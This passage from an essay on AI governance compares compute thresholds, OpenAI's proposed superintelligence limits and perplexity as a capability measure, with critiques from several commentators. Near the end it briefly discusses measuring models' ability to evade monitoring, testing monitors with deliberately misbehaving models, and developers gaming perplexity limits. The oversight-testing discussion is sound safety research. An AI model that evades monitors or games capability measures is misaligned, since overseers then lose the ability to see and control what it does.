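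The gap will tend to grow as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes $2\times10^{26}$ operations today is above California's line, but in two years a developer could build an equally capable model with $5\times10^{25}$ and stay below it. The line also excludes computing that a model uses after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that ability comes from larger training runs, just as companies were turning to models that use more computing to reason when they answer.

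The threshold can also cover models that pose little special risk. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations to train, which is above the European threshold. GPT-4 was among the best models in 2023, but many cheaper models have since surpassed it.

The AI Act allows for both kinds of error. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that it isn't one. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the case, but people still judge the model's abilities. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) combined a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations with a requirement that the developer have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. The size requirement spares small companies the paperwork, but it would also exempt a small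 company with a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may eventually need less computing, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are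 no limits".

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average prediction error that language-model researchers had been reducing for years. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

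Different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, because each company divides text into fragments in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 3,600 bits. If one company's method divides the passage into 1,200 fragments and the other's into 1,800, the errors are 3 and 2 bits per fragment, and the second model looks much better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would correct for this, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment wouldn't be hard.

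A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over part of that period, the total score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test more than doubled. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of this progress.

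Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of this one. First, GPT-4.5 predicts text better than OpenAI's o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's index of overall ability, 137 against 149 (his figures, given in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026), so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a developer could change its training to worsen a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. Third, companies facing a limit on the first stage would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend.

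Perplexity also can't measure how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even quite small language models at predicting the next fragment of text. By this measure, AI overtook people before ChatGPT existed, when AI could do very little of their work.

Most tests that do include people stop being informative once a machine outperforms those people. A system that outperforms every adult in a sample gets 100% in a cognitive profile, whether it is slightly or vastly better than the best of them. Chess is an exception, because ratings come from the results of games and machines can play one another. At any level, a 400-point lead in rating means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker player in games between them. There is no such contest for scientific judgement or political persuasion.

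Someone would also have to choose which people to compare the model with. A limit relative to the median adult would be far stricter than one relative to a large research institute. If the comparison is with people who use AI, each better assistant raises their ability and therefore the limit on the next model. That rising limit would make Downes's complaint hard to answer.

Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Altman and Brockman likewise want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Testers can measure this without comparing anyone's intelligence, by instructing a model to misbehave in known ways while it works and counting how often the monitors notice.
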